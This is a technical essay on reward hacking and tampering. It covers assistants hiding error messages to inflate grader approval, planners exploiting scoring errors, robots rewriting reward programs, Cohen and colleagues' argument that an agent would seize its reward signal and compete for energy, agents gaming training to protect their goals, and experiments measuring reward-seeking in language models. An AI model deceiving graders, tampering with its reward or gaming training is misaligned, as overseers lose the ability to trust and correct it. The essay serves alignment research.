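where $B$ is the grader's belief about what happened. Hibbard's function used the agent's beliefs, so the agent had a reason to keep them accurate. This one uses the grader's beliefs, and the agent can do well by making them too favourable.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the user reads a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. When the log contains nothing about a package, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose that a successful installation is worth 10, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair, and skipping the package 0. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed, and that successes look the same with or without the command. Then an open attempt is worth $5 - 2 = 3$ on average,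 and an attempt with hidden errors is worth $5 - 3 = 2$. If the user thinks there is a 25% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, silence seems worth −1.5, and hiding errors appears to be worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-1.5) = 4.25.$$

The assistant learns to hide its errors. With these numbers it would stop only if the user's suspicion rose above 2/3.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the AI looks better than the best policy would and the grader overestimates it more. A suspicious grader can cause problems too. A user who assumes that silence means the assistant did nothing may teach it to print long logs that nobody wants to read. They call this overjustification, or giving up real value to stop the grader from underestimating the work. They compare it to a student who spends a whole hour with a supervisor going over last week's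 results, leaving no time to plan the next step. Their main theorem is that when no policy both is the best and looks the best, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices without learning a separate reward function.

Keeping a planner's reward function fixed doesn't solve this problem. If the planner learned the function from such graders, it will apply their mistaken judgements to every future it predicts, so it may give the plan a high score even when it correctly predicts the hidden failure.

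If the designers knew what the grader believed, they could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated graders in four cases where ordinary RLHF learned the wrong behaviour. Accounting for the grader's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these results to luck. In the fourth, the feedback wasn't enough to determine what the grader wanted. A success with the error-hiding command looked the same as a success without it, so the grader's choices revealed only an average of the two values. A reward function that gave a very high value to success with the command would have fitted the feedback just as well. Graders could ask the AI about what they hadn't seen, but this would help only if it answered honestly.

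Lang and Forré (2025) develop the correction further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They use the example of an early experiment in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Graders watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designers know that a grader thought the hand was holding the ball, they can count the approval as evidence in favour of grasping, without crediting the AI for putting the hand in front of the ball.

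Nobody forms a belief about every detail of a long computer log, so Lang and Forré describe the grader's beliefs using a limited number of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". The grader's feedback then identifies the true values completely if the grader's beliefs across all observations cover, in combination, every mixture of features that can occur. If the grader never sees a case where holding and hovering look different, no amount of feedback can do this. Designers also don't have a list of the features that people use, so Lang and Forré propose taking a larger set from the internal representations of an existing AI model. This would work if the human features are simple combinations of the model's, but the proposal is preliminary and they haven't tested it in practice.

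## What planning systems score in practice and the errors their search finds

The theory takes a planner's scoring function as given, but in practice engineers have to write it, train it, or show the system a picture of the result they want. Their choice determines which of the two formal rules the system resembles and which errors its search can exploit.

### Where the score comes from

Model-predictive control, a long-established engineering method, uses the cycle of planning, acting and replanning described earlier, and picks the plan with the lowest cost. The designers often define the cost themselves, for example as the distance between a robot's hand and a cup. PETS, a research system from 2018, learns its world model but needs its designers to supply the true reward function. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) count this as a limitation in *The LoCA Regret*. PETS is a clear example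 of a current-function planner because it scores predicted states with the supplied function and never has to predict a reward signal.

Most of the other systems reviewed also learn the reward function. MuZero, which plays board games and Atari games, learns to predict the reward that follows an action. So do PlaNet and Dreamer, which control simulated bodies from camera images. MuZero and PlaNet search through predicted futures before they act. Dreamer uses predicted futures to train a policy, which then acts without a search.

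A learned reward predictor can look like a current function, since the planner applies it to futures that haven't happened. But engineers train it to match the rewards that have actually arrived, so it estimates received reward. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the simplest version. After receiving reward $R$ for action $a$ in state $s$, the agent corrects its estimate $\hat r$:

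$$\hat r(s,a) \leftarrow \hat r(s,a) + \alpha\,[R - \hat r(s,a)].$$

Suppose the cleaning robot plans with such a predictor and $\alpha$ is 0.1. It has never rewritten its reward program, and its estimate for doing so is 0. After subtracting 1 for effort, it scores the rewrite at −1, below the 8 for cleaning. Then it rewrites the program once by accident and receives 100. The estimate rises to 10, the plan now scores 9, and the robot prefers rewriting to cleaning. This robot behaves like a received-reward planner where it has relevant experience, but elsewhere its choices depend on how the predictor generalises.

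AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi, is given the rules of the game but can rarely search to the end. It follows promising lines of play for some moves. If a line reaches the end of the game, the search uses the true result. Otherwise, it scores the position reached with a learned value function. That function is trained to estimate the final result using the results of games the program played against itself, so it also estimates received reward. In chess this makes no practical difference, because no sequence of moves alters the program that records who won. It could matter for a robot whose world model included the computer that scores it.

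Other planners use no reward. An engineer gives the system an image of the desired result, and an encoder turns it into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the image. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot planner that looks for actions it predicts will lead to an embedding as close as possible to the goal image's.

| What the planner scores with | Examples | Closest formal rule |
|---|---|---|
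| A cost or reward function supplied by the designers | PETS | Current-function planning |
| A learned predictor of reward | MuZero, PlaNet, Dreamer | Received-reward planning, as far as the predictor is accurate |
| A learned value function at the end of a short search | AlphaZero, MuZero | Received-reward planning, as far as the value function is accurate |
| Distance to a goal embedding | V-JEPA 2, RoboJEPA | Current-function planning over predicted observations |

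### One planning step in RoboJEPA

RoboJEPA is an unusually large goal-image system. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained its world models on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 robot platforms. The largest model has 8 billion parameters.

At step $t$, a fixed encoder turns the camera images into an embedding $z_t$. The world model $g$ predicts the next embedding from the past embeddings, the actions $a$, and the robot's own readings of its position, $s$:

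$$\hat z_{t+1} = g(z_{\le t},\, a_{\le t},\, s_{\le t}).$$

Feeding each prediction back into $g$ gives a prediction $H$ steps ahead. If $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal image, the planner looks for

$$a^\star_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\min_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \big\|\hat z_{t+H} - z_g\big\|_1 .$$

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. For example, if each embedding had only three numbers and the goal were (1, 0, 2), a plan that leads to (1, 1, 2) would be at distance 1 and a plan that leads to (0, 0, 0) would be at distance 3. The planner would rank the first plan higher.

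RoboJEPA can't try every possible action sequence, so it uses the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of random sequences, predicts where each would lead, keeps those that end closest to the goal, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to the ones it kept. After several rounds, the sequences it draws are similar to one another. The robot then acts, takes a new image, and plans again. Each plan takes several seconds to compute with the largest model, even when several processors share the work.

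On a real robot arm with a single goal image, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. For a model half the size, the success rates were 60%, 30% and 21%. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. The score was the same kind of distance for every model, so these differences come from the quality of the predictions.

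No reward signal enters this calculation. RoboJEPA also plans as if it will carry out the whole sequence, without allowing for someone changing the goal image halfway. That makes it an ignorant planner in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, with no reason to guard its goal or seek a new one. But it scores predicted camera images, so a photograph of a lifted cup held in front of both cameras would bring the distance close to zero. The scoring rule does not prevent this, but an arm that plans only a few movements ahead has little chance of arranging it.

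### Changing what an outcome is worth

Researchers can test how an animal's scoring function works even if they can't read it. They change what an outcome is worth to the animal, without letting it experience the action and outcome together again, and watch its next choice. If the animal has stored only how rewarding each action was, it will choose as before, but if it predicts the outcome and evaluates it afresh, its choice will change at once.

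Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, some mice had two daily sessions and others, the overtrained mice, had seven. Before each test, the mice could drink one flavour freely for 45 minutes. During the ten-minute test, the lever delivered nothing, so they couldn't learn anything new about the drink. The briefly trained mice pressed less if they had just had their fill of the flavour the lever used to deliver, while the overtrained mice pressed about as much either way. When the researchers inhibited a brain region involved in habits, the overtrained mice became sensitive to the drink's value again, which suggests they had known what the lever produced all along.

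A rat could press one lever less because its general hunger has changed. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a test that addresses this by using two levers and two foods. Rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten than on the other lever. *Stimulus control of habits* shows why the tests withhold the reward. Some rats had learned to avoid sucrose pellets after injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They pressed as much as other rats while no pellets arrived, but less than the others once the pellets returned and they could learn from the new experience.

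These tests distinguish habits from planning, but not the two planning rules from each other. A received-reward planner that had often been full would predict less reward from food on a full stomach, so it would press less too.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, removed that kind of experience. Twelve rats learned that when a certain metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube would deliver a salty solution they found disgusting into their mouths. The solution was 9% sodium chloride, about three times as salty as seawater. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. Another lever predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing.

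The researchers then gave the rats injections that created a severe salt deficiency, which they had never experienced. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats went to it on its first appearance, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their response to the other levers didn't change. When the rats later tasted the salt solution, they showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure as before. After their salt levels recovered, they lost most of their interest in the lever.

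A predictor trained only on the rewards these rats had received would have scored the lever badly, because every taste of the solution had been unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge propose that the rats remembered the sensation and evaluated it with their present bodily state. They use a formula in which a factor $\kappa$ adjusts the learned value $r_t$ of the cue:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

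If we ignore the last term, a cue with a learned value of −2 stays at −2 when $\kappa = 1$ and rises to +3 when $\log\kappa = 5$. The factor has to be specific to salt, because the sugar lever did not become more attractive. The formula does not specify how the brain makes it so.

This is good evidence that an animal can apply a present evaluation to an outcome it has never enjoyed, but weaker evidence about planning, because approaching a lever that predicts salt is a reaction to a cue and does not get the rat any salt. Robinson and Berridge cite other experiments in which salt-deprived rats did not act to get salt until they had tasted it in their new state, but also an older one in which such rats did press more on a lever paired with salt. None of these experiments let the animals change their own evaluation of the outcome, which is where the two formal rules would disagree.

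### The same test for artificial agents

van Seijen and colleagues adapted the idea for machines. Their environment has two end points, worth 4 and 2, and the agent first learns to head for the 4. Its reward then drops to 1, and the agent starts every attempt so close to that end point that it can't get away. It sees the new reward but gets no practice in going to the other end. Once it can start elsewhere, a planner with an up-to-date reward estimate should head straight for the 2.

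A simple planner on a small grid adapted to the change immediately, but MuZero, on a task with a car in a valley, didn't. The researchers scored each agent by counting training steps after the change, weighted by the share of test runs that failed. MuZero's best score was about 2,240, compared with 7,300 for a standard model-free agent and 0 for an ideal planner.

Wan and colleagues found that PlaNet and DreamerV2 also failed a version of the test that used a simulated arm. Both learn the reward from a large store of past experience. The agents kept overestimating the end point that had lost value if the store still held the old rewards. If the researchers emptied it, the agents learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. The same failure can also occur if an agent updates its value function only for the situations it is in, or if its world model's predictions still reflect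 its old policy. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that ordinary PlaNet and Dreamer agents still failed, while versions that used several models for different parts of the environment adapted.

Giving a goal-image planner a new image changes its next plan, but a planner that learns its reward function may take a long time to apply a correction to all of its behaviour. People could mistake this delay for resistance, though it can happen without any motive to preserve the old function.

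### Why a search finds errors

Suppose a planner compares several plans that are all worth exactly 10, and its score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The scores average 10, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which averages 13.1 when there are ten plans and 16.5 when there are 1,000. Picking the highest score favours plans whose errors happen to be positive, so scores can be right on average and still be too high for the chosen plan. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

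The error is harmless as long as all plans are equally good. The next case adds a familiar plan that is worth 12 and has an exact score.

| Number of uncertain plans worth 10 | Average of their highest score | Chance that the planner picks the plan worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 84% |
| 10 | 13.1 | 18% |
| 100 | 15.0 | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | Almost 0 |

With one uncertain plan, the average result is 11.7. With 100 it is 10, so searching more widely has made the outcome worse.

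None of this is reward tampering, because the scoring function and its inputs are intact. The planner can exploit its own mistakes without representing them. If the mistake is in the world model, the plan visibly fails and the robot can plan again. A mistake in the scoring function is harder to notice, because the outcome matches the prediction and still gets a high score.

### Plans that work only in the world model

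Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners that minimise the distance to a goal embedding find a working plan and then replace it with one that fails. They ran each search for its usual number of rounds and tried out the best plan after every round. They counted a problem as lost if an earlier plan had solved it and the final plan didn't.

In one task, an agent has to get through a door in a wall. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. By round 30, the planner failed 52% of the problems it had solved in any earlier round. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven of them failed between 14% and 68% of the problems they had previously solved, and the other six failed at most 8%.

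They traced the failures at the wall to a fault in the training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, and the world model had learned to underestimate how far an action would move the agent. The search found actions that were too large but looked right according to the model's mistaken predictions. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%.

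The distance predicted by the world model barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most failing plans also ended in predicted scenes that looked as realistic as real ones.

Replanning hid much of the problem. The usual procedure for the wall task stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and lets the agent replan. With this procedure, the agent succeeded 88% of the time after its second plan. A benchmark that reports only success with replanning can therefore hide how often the search ends in a bad plan.

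### High scores from an imperfect reward model

A language model can search in a similar way by writing $n$ answers and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. Best-of-$n$, as this is called, is a one-step planner with a learned scoring function. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect of more intensive search, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold score first rose with the square root of the distance between the optimised system and the original one, then levelled off or fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

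The 2022 experiments didn't establish how the peak depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified case in which the true values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons between answers in the training data, $p$ the share of known answers that are relevant to a given question, and $K$ the distance from the original system. The average gain in true value is at most

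$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

For best-of-$n$, the usual formula for $K$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives $K \approx 8$ when picking from 8,192 answers. If $p$ is 1%, 600 comparisons limit the gain to about 2.3 standard deviations, however long the search continues. With 300,000 comparisons, the number of answers sets the limit instead, at 4.0 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues checked the pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which fitted far better than $M$ or $\sqrt M$. For the smallest reward model, plain $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well. Under either fit, each further improvement takes many times more feedback than the one before.

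The limit implies that a longer search eventually stops helping, but not that it must do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the model still ranks the answers perfectly, so best-of-$n$ does no harm. Other errors can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The effect depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of answer that the search can reach.

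Training can do the searching too. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained language models on medical and science questions, with a cheap judge model scoring each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for a model of 8 billion parameters peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A judge that was merely too strict or too lenient by a fixed amount couldn't make the two curves diverge like this. The stronger judge may have changing errors of its own, but the trained models' answers had also become more uniform, as one would expect if they had settled on a template. (Whether such a model comes to aim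 at the judge's approval is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

### Defences and what they cost

One remedy is to penalise uncertain scores. In the example above, the planner could subtract two standard deviations, or 4 points, from the score of every uncertain plan. With 100 such plans, it would then pick the plan worth 12 about 87% of the time, compared with almost never without the penalty. With 1,000 plans the figure drops to 26%, so the penalty has to grow with the number of plans. The penalty also makes the planner reject good plans. If there were a single uncertain plan and it really was worth 15, the planner would still reject it about 69% of the time.

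The planner also needs an estimate of how uncertain each score is. Engineers often train several models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. On the wall task, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five world models and raised success from 39% to 61%. They had to train four extra models, and the result was still well below the 82% they got by correcting the data. Models trained on the same faulty data can make the same mistake, which a penalty on disagreement won't detect.

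Stopping the search early requires no extra computation, but finding the right stopping point requires testing plans in the real environment. Stopping early raised success on the wall task to 56%. Limiting actions to the range in the training data gave 52% on that task but lowered success on two others, and such a limit cannot exclude bad combinations of actions that are each within the range.

Tian and colleagues got further by checking whether a plan agrees with its own predicted future. A small network looks at successive predicted states and estimates the total movement between them. If the planned actions don't add up to that movement, the plan gets a penalty $r$ on top of its predicted cost $\hat c$:

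$$\tilde c = \hat c + \lambda r.$$

This raised success on the wall task to 76% and added at most about 3% to planning time. But it brought no significant gain on planners that had few problems to begin with, and in one case success dropped from 67% to 52%. They recommend testing a planner first to see whether it needs the repair.

Another approach is to retrain the world model on the plans that exploit its errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does this repeatedly, adding corrected versions of the planner's trajectories to the training data. This requires finding out what those plans would actually do, which is easy in a simulator but can be slow or dangerous with a physical machine.

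For reward models, Yang and colleagues randomly left out some of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut would raise the reward every time. Leaving out about half the criteria needed no extra judging, but it only reduced the decline on the science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4.

Short planning horizons give prediction errors less time to build up, but they also rule out plans that must first move away from the goal. When Zholus and colleagues put a kitchen appliance between a simulated robot arm and its target, the arm could not reach the target by moving straight towards it. Models trained mainly on short predictions performed unreliably, and larger ones often did worse than smaller ones. Training on predictions ten steps long fixed much of this, but each training step took more computation.

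A planner that uses a learned value function to estimate reward beyond its horizon can still be misled by errors in that function at the end of its search. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a value function also assigns values to situations the agent has never explored, and that these values are often nonsensical. Where the function is steep, a small error in a predicted state can cause a large error in its value. A search for the highest value will tend to select states whose values are overestimated.

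## Whether an agent trained on reward comes to plan for reward

A planner can exploit errors in its scoring function without caring about reward itself, so how training on reward shapes an agent's aims is a separate question. If training tends to produce received-reward planners, more capable agents will look for ways to control the reward signal. If it produces habits, or goals such as clean floors, the danger is that these are slightly wrong. For years theorists argued over this question. Since late 2025, researchers have also run experiments on large language models, though most of these measure something weaker than a plan to receive reward.

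### Why a learner might go after the signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to suspect that its reward depends on the signal and not on the task. In their example, a box has a screen that shows how well the world is going, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the screen and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The designers want the agent to learn that reward is the number on the screen, but it could also hypothesise that reward is the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses make the same predictions as long as nothing blocks the camera. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the second one, because every high reward the agent has had came with a high reading.

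The agent can distinguish the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step honestly and has 1,000 steps left. It gives up at most 0.6 by running the test. If reward follows the camera, it can then receive 1 at every step and gain about 400 in total, so the test is worthwhile once the agent gives that hypothesis a probability above about 0.15%. By comparison, with the same honest reward, Ring and Orseau's reward agent would need a probability of about 71% before it was sure to commit itself permanently to the delusion box. The paper test can only show that reward follows the camera, because the camera does supply the reward.

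The agent then has a reason to protect the arrangement. In The Decoder's account, the agent keeps trying to raise the probability that the camera will see a 1 forever. Because it can always use more energy to guard against asteroids, cosmic rays or people who might interfere, it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about how its environment works.
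- It understands what it could gain or lose by learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
- It doesn't start out with a strong bias towards the hypothesis that its designers prefer.
- Testing the two hypotheses against each other costs little, whichever of them is true.
- If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably manage it.
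- A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

Some of these clearly fail for current systems. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the fifth doesn't hold for a simple AI with restricted actions, though internet access could give it many complex actions. The third is more debatable. Designers might try to bias the agent towards the intended hypothesis, but they would need to know how to describe that hypothesis to it.

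Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies and raise concerns about each. An agent could plan only for the near future, avoid risk, imitate people, or infer its goal from people's behaviour. It could also be a quantiliser, which picks at random from the better actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take.

All six assumptions concern what a capable agent would believe and do if it wanted whatever its reward turned out to depend on. An agent that only wants clean floors could also work out that its reward comes through a camera, but it would have no use for that information.

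### What a policy update does

Alex Turner disputed that starting point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and would also reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. A reward optimiser trained to eat pizza, for example, would choose getting the reward without eating over eating without the reward. Turner argues that reward shapes how an agent tends to act but need not become the agent's goal. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from experience.

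REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, shows the reasoning. If $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$, and $R$ is the reward that followed, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward only determines how far to move in that direction. Suppose a cleaning robot is equally likely to mop or stand still, has a single parameter that controls this choice, and receives a reward of 8 for mopping. With $\alpha = 0.1$, mopping once raises the probability of mopping to 60%, and mopping a second time raises it to 67%. The training program uses the reward to compute each update and then discards it, so the robot never needs to perceive it.

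This process can't reinforce an action that the robot never takes, however much reward the action would bring. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of holding up a picture on each attempt, it has only about a 1% chance of doing so even once in 10,000 attempts. Meanwhile, every success at mopping makes the robot less likely to hold up the picture. Turner's argument therefore depends on how much the robot explores.

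Language models weaken this part of the argument, because they are trained on text about reinforcement learning and can come up with an exploit without first stumbling on it. More broadly, a model-free method can train a network that does its own planning, and the update neither prevents that planning from aiming at reward nor guarantees that it will. Turner's stated limit leaves open whether reward is the target of planners such as MuZero, which predict reward and search for plans that bring a lot of it. Calling reward their target seems fair.

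Cheating on tests is consistent with Turner's argument. A coding model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an unintended solution that earned reward. It may cheat again out of habit, and the habit could persist even if the engineers stopped rewarding it. A reward optimiser would drop the habit once it learned that another behaviour earned more reward. Experiments can test this difference by changing what the model believes about its reward.

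### Whether training can penalise wanting reward

Abram Demski replies that no reward can penalise an agent for modelling the reward process correctly. Suppose engineers notice a robot holding up pictures and start to punish this behaviour. A robot that loves pictures loses reward, but one that correctly models how the engineers give rewards predicts the punishment and mops instead, so it loses nothing. If the engineers later make a mistake, the second robot can exploit it. Any other goal will conflict with the reward process in some situation and lose the agent reward, but an agent that wants reward and understands where it comes from never loses reward this way.

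This argument shows that training can't easily remove the goal of receiving reward once an agent has it, but not that the agent will acquire that goal. Training also doesn't penalise a robot that wants clean floors, as long as the engineers reward exactly the actions that lead to clean floors. An agent can model the reward process correctly without wanting reward, just as an employee can understand a bonus scheme but work for other reasons.

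Turner answers that the order of training matters. If the robot comes to value clean floors early, when it understands little about its own training, it will already have a goal by the time it can model the reward process, and will use that goal to judge its options. It can see that pursuing the reward signal would lead to dirty floors and might change what it wants, so it has a reason not to. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simple model to illustrate the related idea that an agent's state before heavy reinforcement learning affects what that training reinforces. Behaviour that is already common gets more chances to earn reward, so it tends to become even more common.

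An awkward consequence of Turner's answer is that an agent may seek reward in order to keep its goal. If it sees that low rewards would lead to changes in that goal, it may do whatever brings high reward during training, including things it would otherwise avoid. It would look like an agent that values reward for its own sake, but its behaviour would change once it no longer expected training to affect it. In the terms used earlier, this agent is a realistic current-function planner that uses received reward to protect its goal.

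### A value function that learns too late

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI whose motivations are built like a brain's, starts from the actor-critic agents described earlier. These agents judge plans with a learned value function and use the reward function only afterwards, to correct the value function. Such an agent only compares plans by how much reward it will get if its value function has learned to do so.

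This arrangement works well enough for most mistakes. Suppose the robot's value function gives a high score to sweeping dirt under the rug. The robot tries it, the owner lifts the rug, the reward is −5, and the value function learns to score similar plans lower.

A plan to edit the reward function breaks the cycle. Suppose that the designers have included a penalty of 1,000 for touching the reward program, but the robot's value function still assigns a high value to rewriting it. The robot rewrites the program, which would have issued the penalty at the next step, so that it issues 100 points instead. The value function is then never corrected, and its estimate of the value of rewriting rises. The designers could punish failed attempts in advance, but the robot might learn from this only to avoid attempts that are likely to fail.

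The same delay can also protect the reward function. If the value function assigns the plan a low value, the robot doesn't carry it out, so it never receives the 100 points that would raise that value. In Byrnes's picture, an agent may come to want reward, depending on what the value function gives credit to. If high reward has always followed thoughts about a clean floor, the value function comes to assign those thoughts a high value. If the agent also understands its own reward signal, the thought "my reward is about to go up" has predicted reward even more reliably, so it may come to have a high value too.

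Byrnes and Demski have discussed whether such an agent counts as an observation-utility maximiser, Dewey's term for an agent that scores predicted histories with a function of its own. There is a good case that it does at the moment of decision, because it applies its current value function and takes no direct account of what its reward program will print later. But Dewey's agent had a fixed function, while training keeps adjusting this agent's function towards a forecast of received reward. A value function that forecast perfectly would assign the rewrite 100 points. So the agent can plan like Dewey's each time it makes a decision and still move towards AIXI through training. How far it moves depends on its experiences and on what it already expects from situations it has never been in.

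A foresighted agent might also avoid the rewrite to keep its present values, as a realistic planner would. To do this, it would need to represent its own future values, which the basic actor-critic design doesn't equip it to do.

### When training would favour reward-seeking

The arguments so far allow several outcomes, so the next question is which of them training would select. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a pattern of thought that gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training rewards. A motivation that fits the rewards perfectly may still lose to one that fits almost as well but was much more likely at the start.

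*Physics of RL* turns this into a small mathematical model. Every attempt at a task either includes reasoning about how to get reward or relies on skills specific to the task. Let $p$ be the share of attempts of the first kind, and let $s_R$ and $s_L$ be the average rewards with and without such reasoning. In its simplest form, the change in $p$ follows an equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(s_R - s_L).$$

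During training, an agent reasons about reward more often as long as doing so gives it an advantage. But its task-specific skills also improve with practice, so the advantage may disappear before the reasoning becomes common. If the agent trains in several environments, the habit of thinking about reward can carry over from one to another, whereas a trick for one kind of task may be useless elsewhere.

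For example, suppose an agent starts one attempt in a million by reasoning about reward. The advantage of doing so is 0.1 at first and falls steadily to zero over 50 units of practice in an environment. The habit carries over completely to new environments, but task-specific skills don't carry over at all.

| Number of environments | Practice in each | Share of attempts with reasoning about reward at the end |
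|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | About 12 in a million |
| 10 | 5 | About 116 in a million |
| 10 | 50 | Nearly all |

The second row uses the same total amount of training as the first, but the reasoning spreads further because the agent never gets enough practice in any one environment to do without it. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be before it prevails. The boundary between where it prevails and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line when initial rarity and training diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

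The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an agent that is thinking about reward. One commenter would add a penalty for the extra reasoning. If thinking about the grader only helps an agent that could already do the task, the agent may do better to skip that reasoning.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues extend this line of work with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantitatively describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They checked the framework on several training procedures and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This is evidence about how a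 trait spreads once it exists, but it doesn't show that a particular commercial model has a reward goal.

"Reward-seeking" in this literature also covers more than planning for reward. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gives the example of an AI whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and separates whether the AI plans ahead from whether it treats the reward process as something it can change. An AI that does both might take over the computer that issues its reward. One that plans ahead but treats the process as fixed might force its user to exercise for ever. Either behaviour could also develop through trial and error, without foresight. *Physics of RL* doesn't separate these cases. It counts a model as reward-seeking if the model habitually thinks about obtaining reward and acts accordingly, and its author's reply to the comment leaves open whether the model thinks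 of reward as a grader's wishes, as whatever will update its parameters, or as a number in memory.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode (one complete attempt at a task). Another agent might want its way of behaving to survive training. The two would behave alike during most of training, but the second might accept a low reward now to gain influence later.

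### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct experiment is by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The experiment resembles those in which researchers changed what an outcome was worth to an animal, except that it changes the model's belief about what earns reward.

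Højmark and colleagues couldn't simply tell the models in the prompt what various people and graders preferred, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. Some models chose the user's preference over the grader's because they thought the evaluators wanted to see this. The researchers therefore trained the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that presented these preferences as fact. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy from them.

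Their early attempts changed one belief at a time, and the results were ambiguous. If a model learns that graders reward a certain style of code and starts to use it, it may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. In the final design, the documents give two parties opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants single quotation marks in code and the user wants double ones, and another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses single quotation marks, the measure is

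$$R(\text{grader wants single, user double}) - R(\text{grader wants double, user single}).$$

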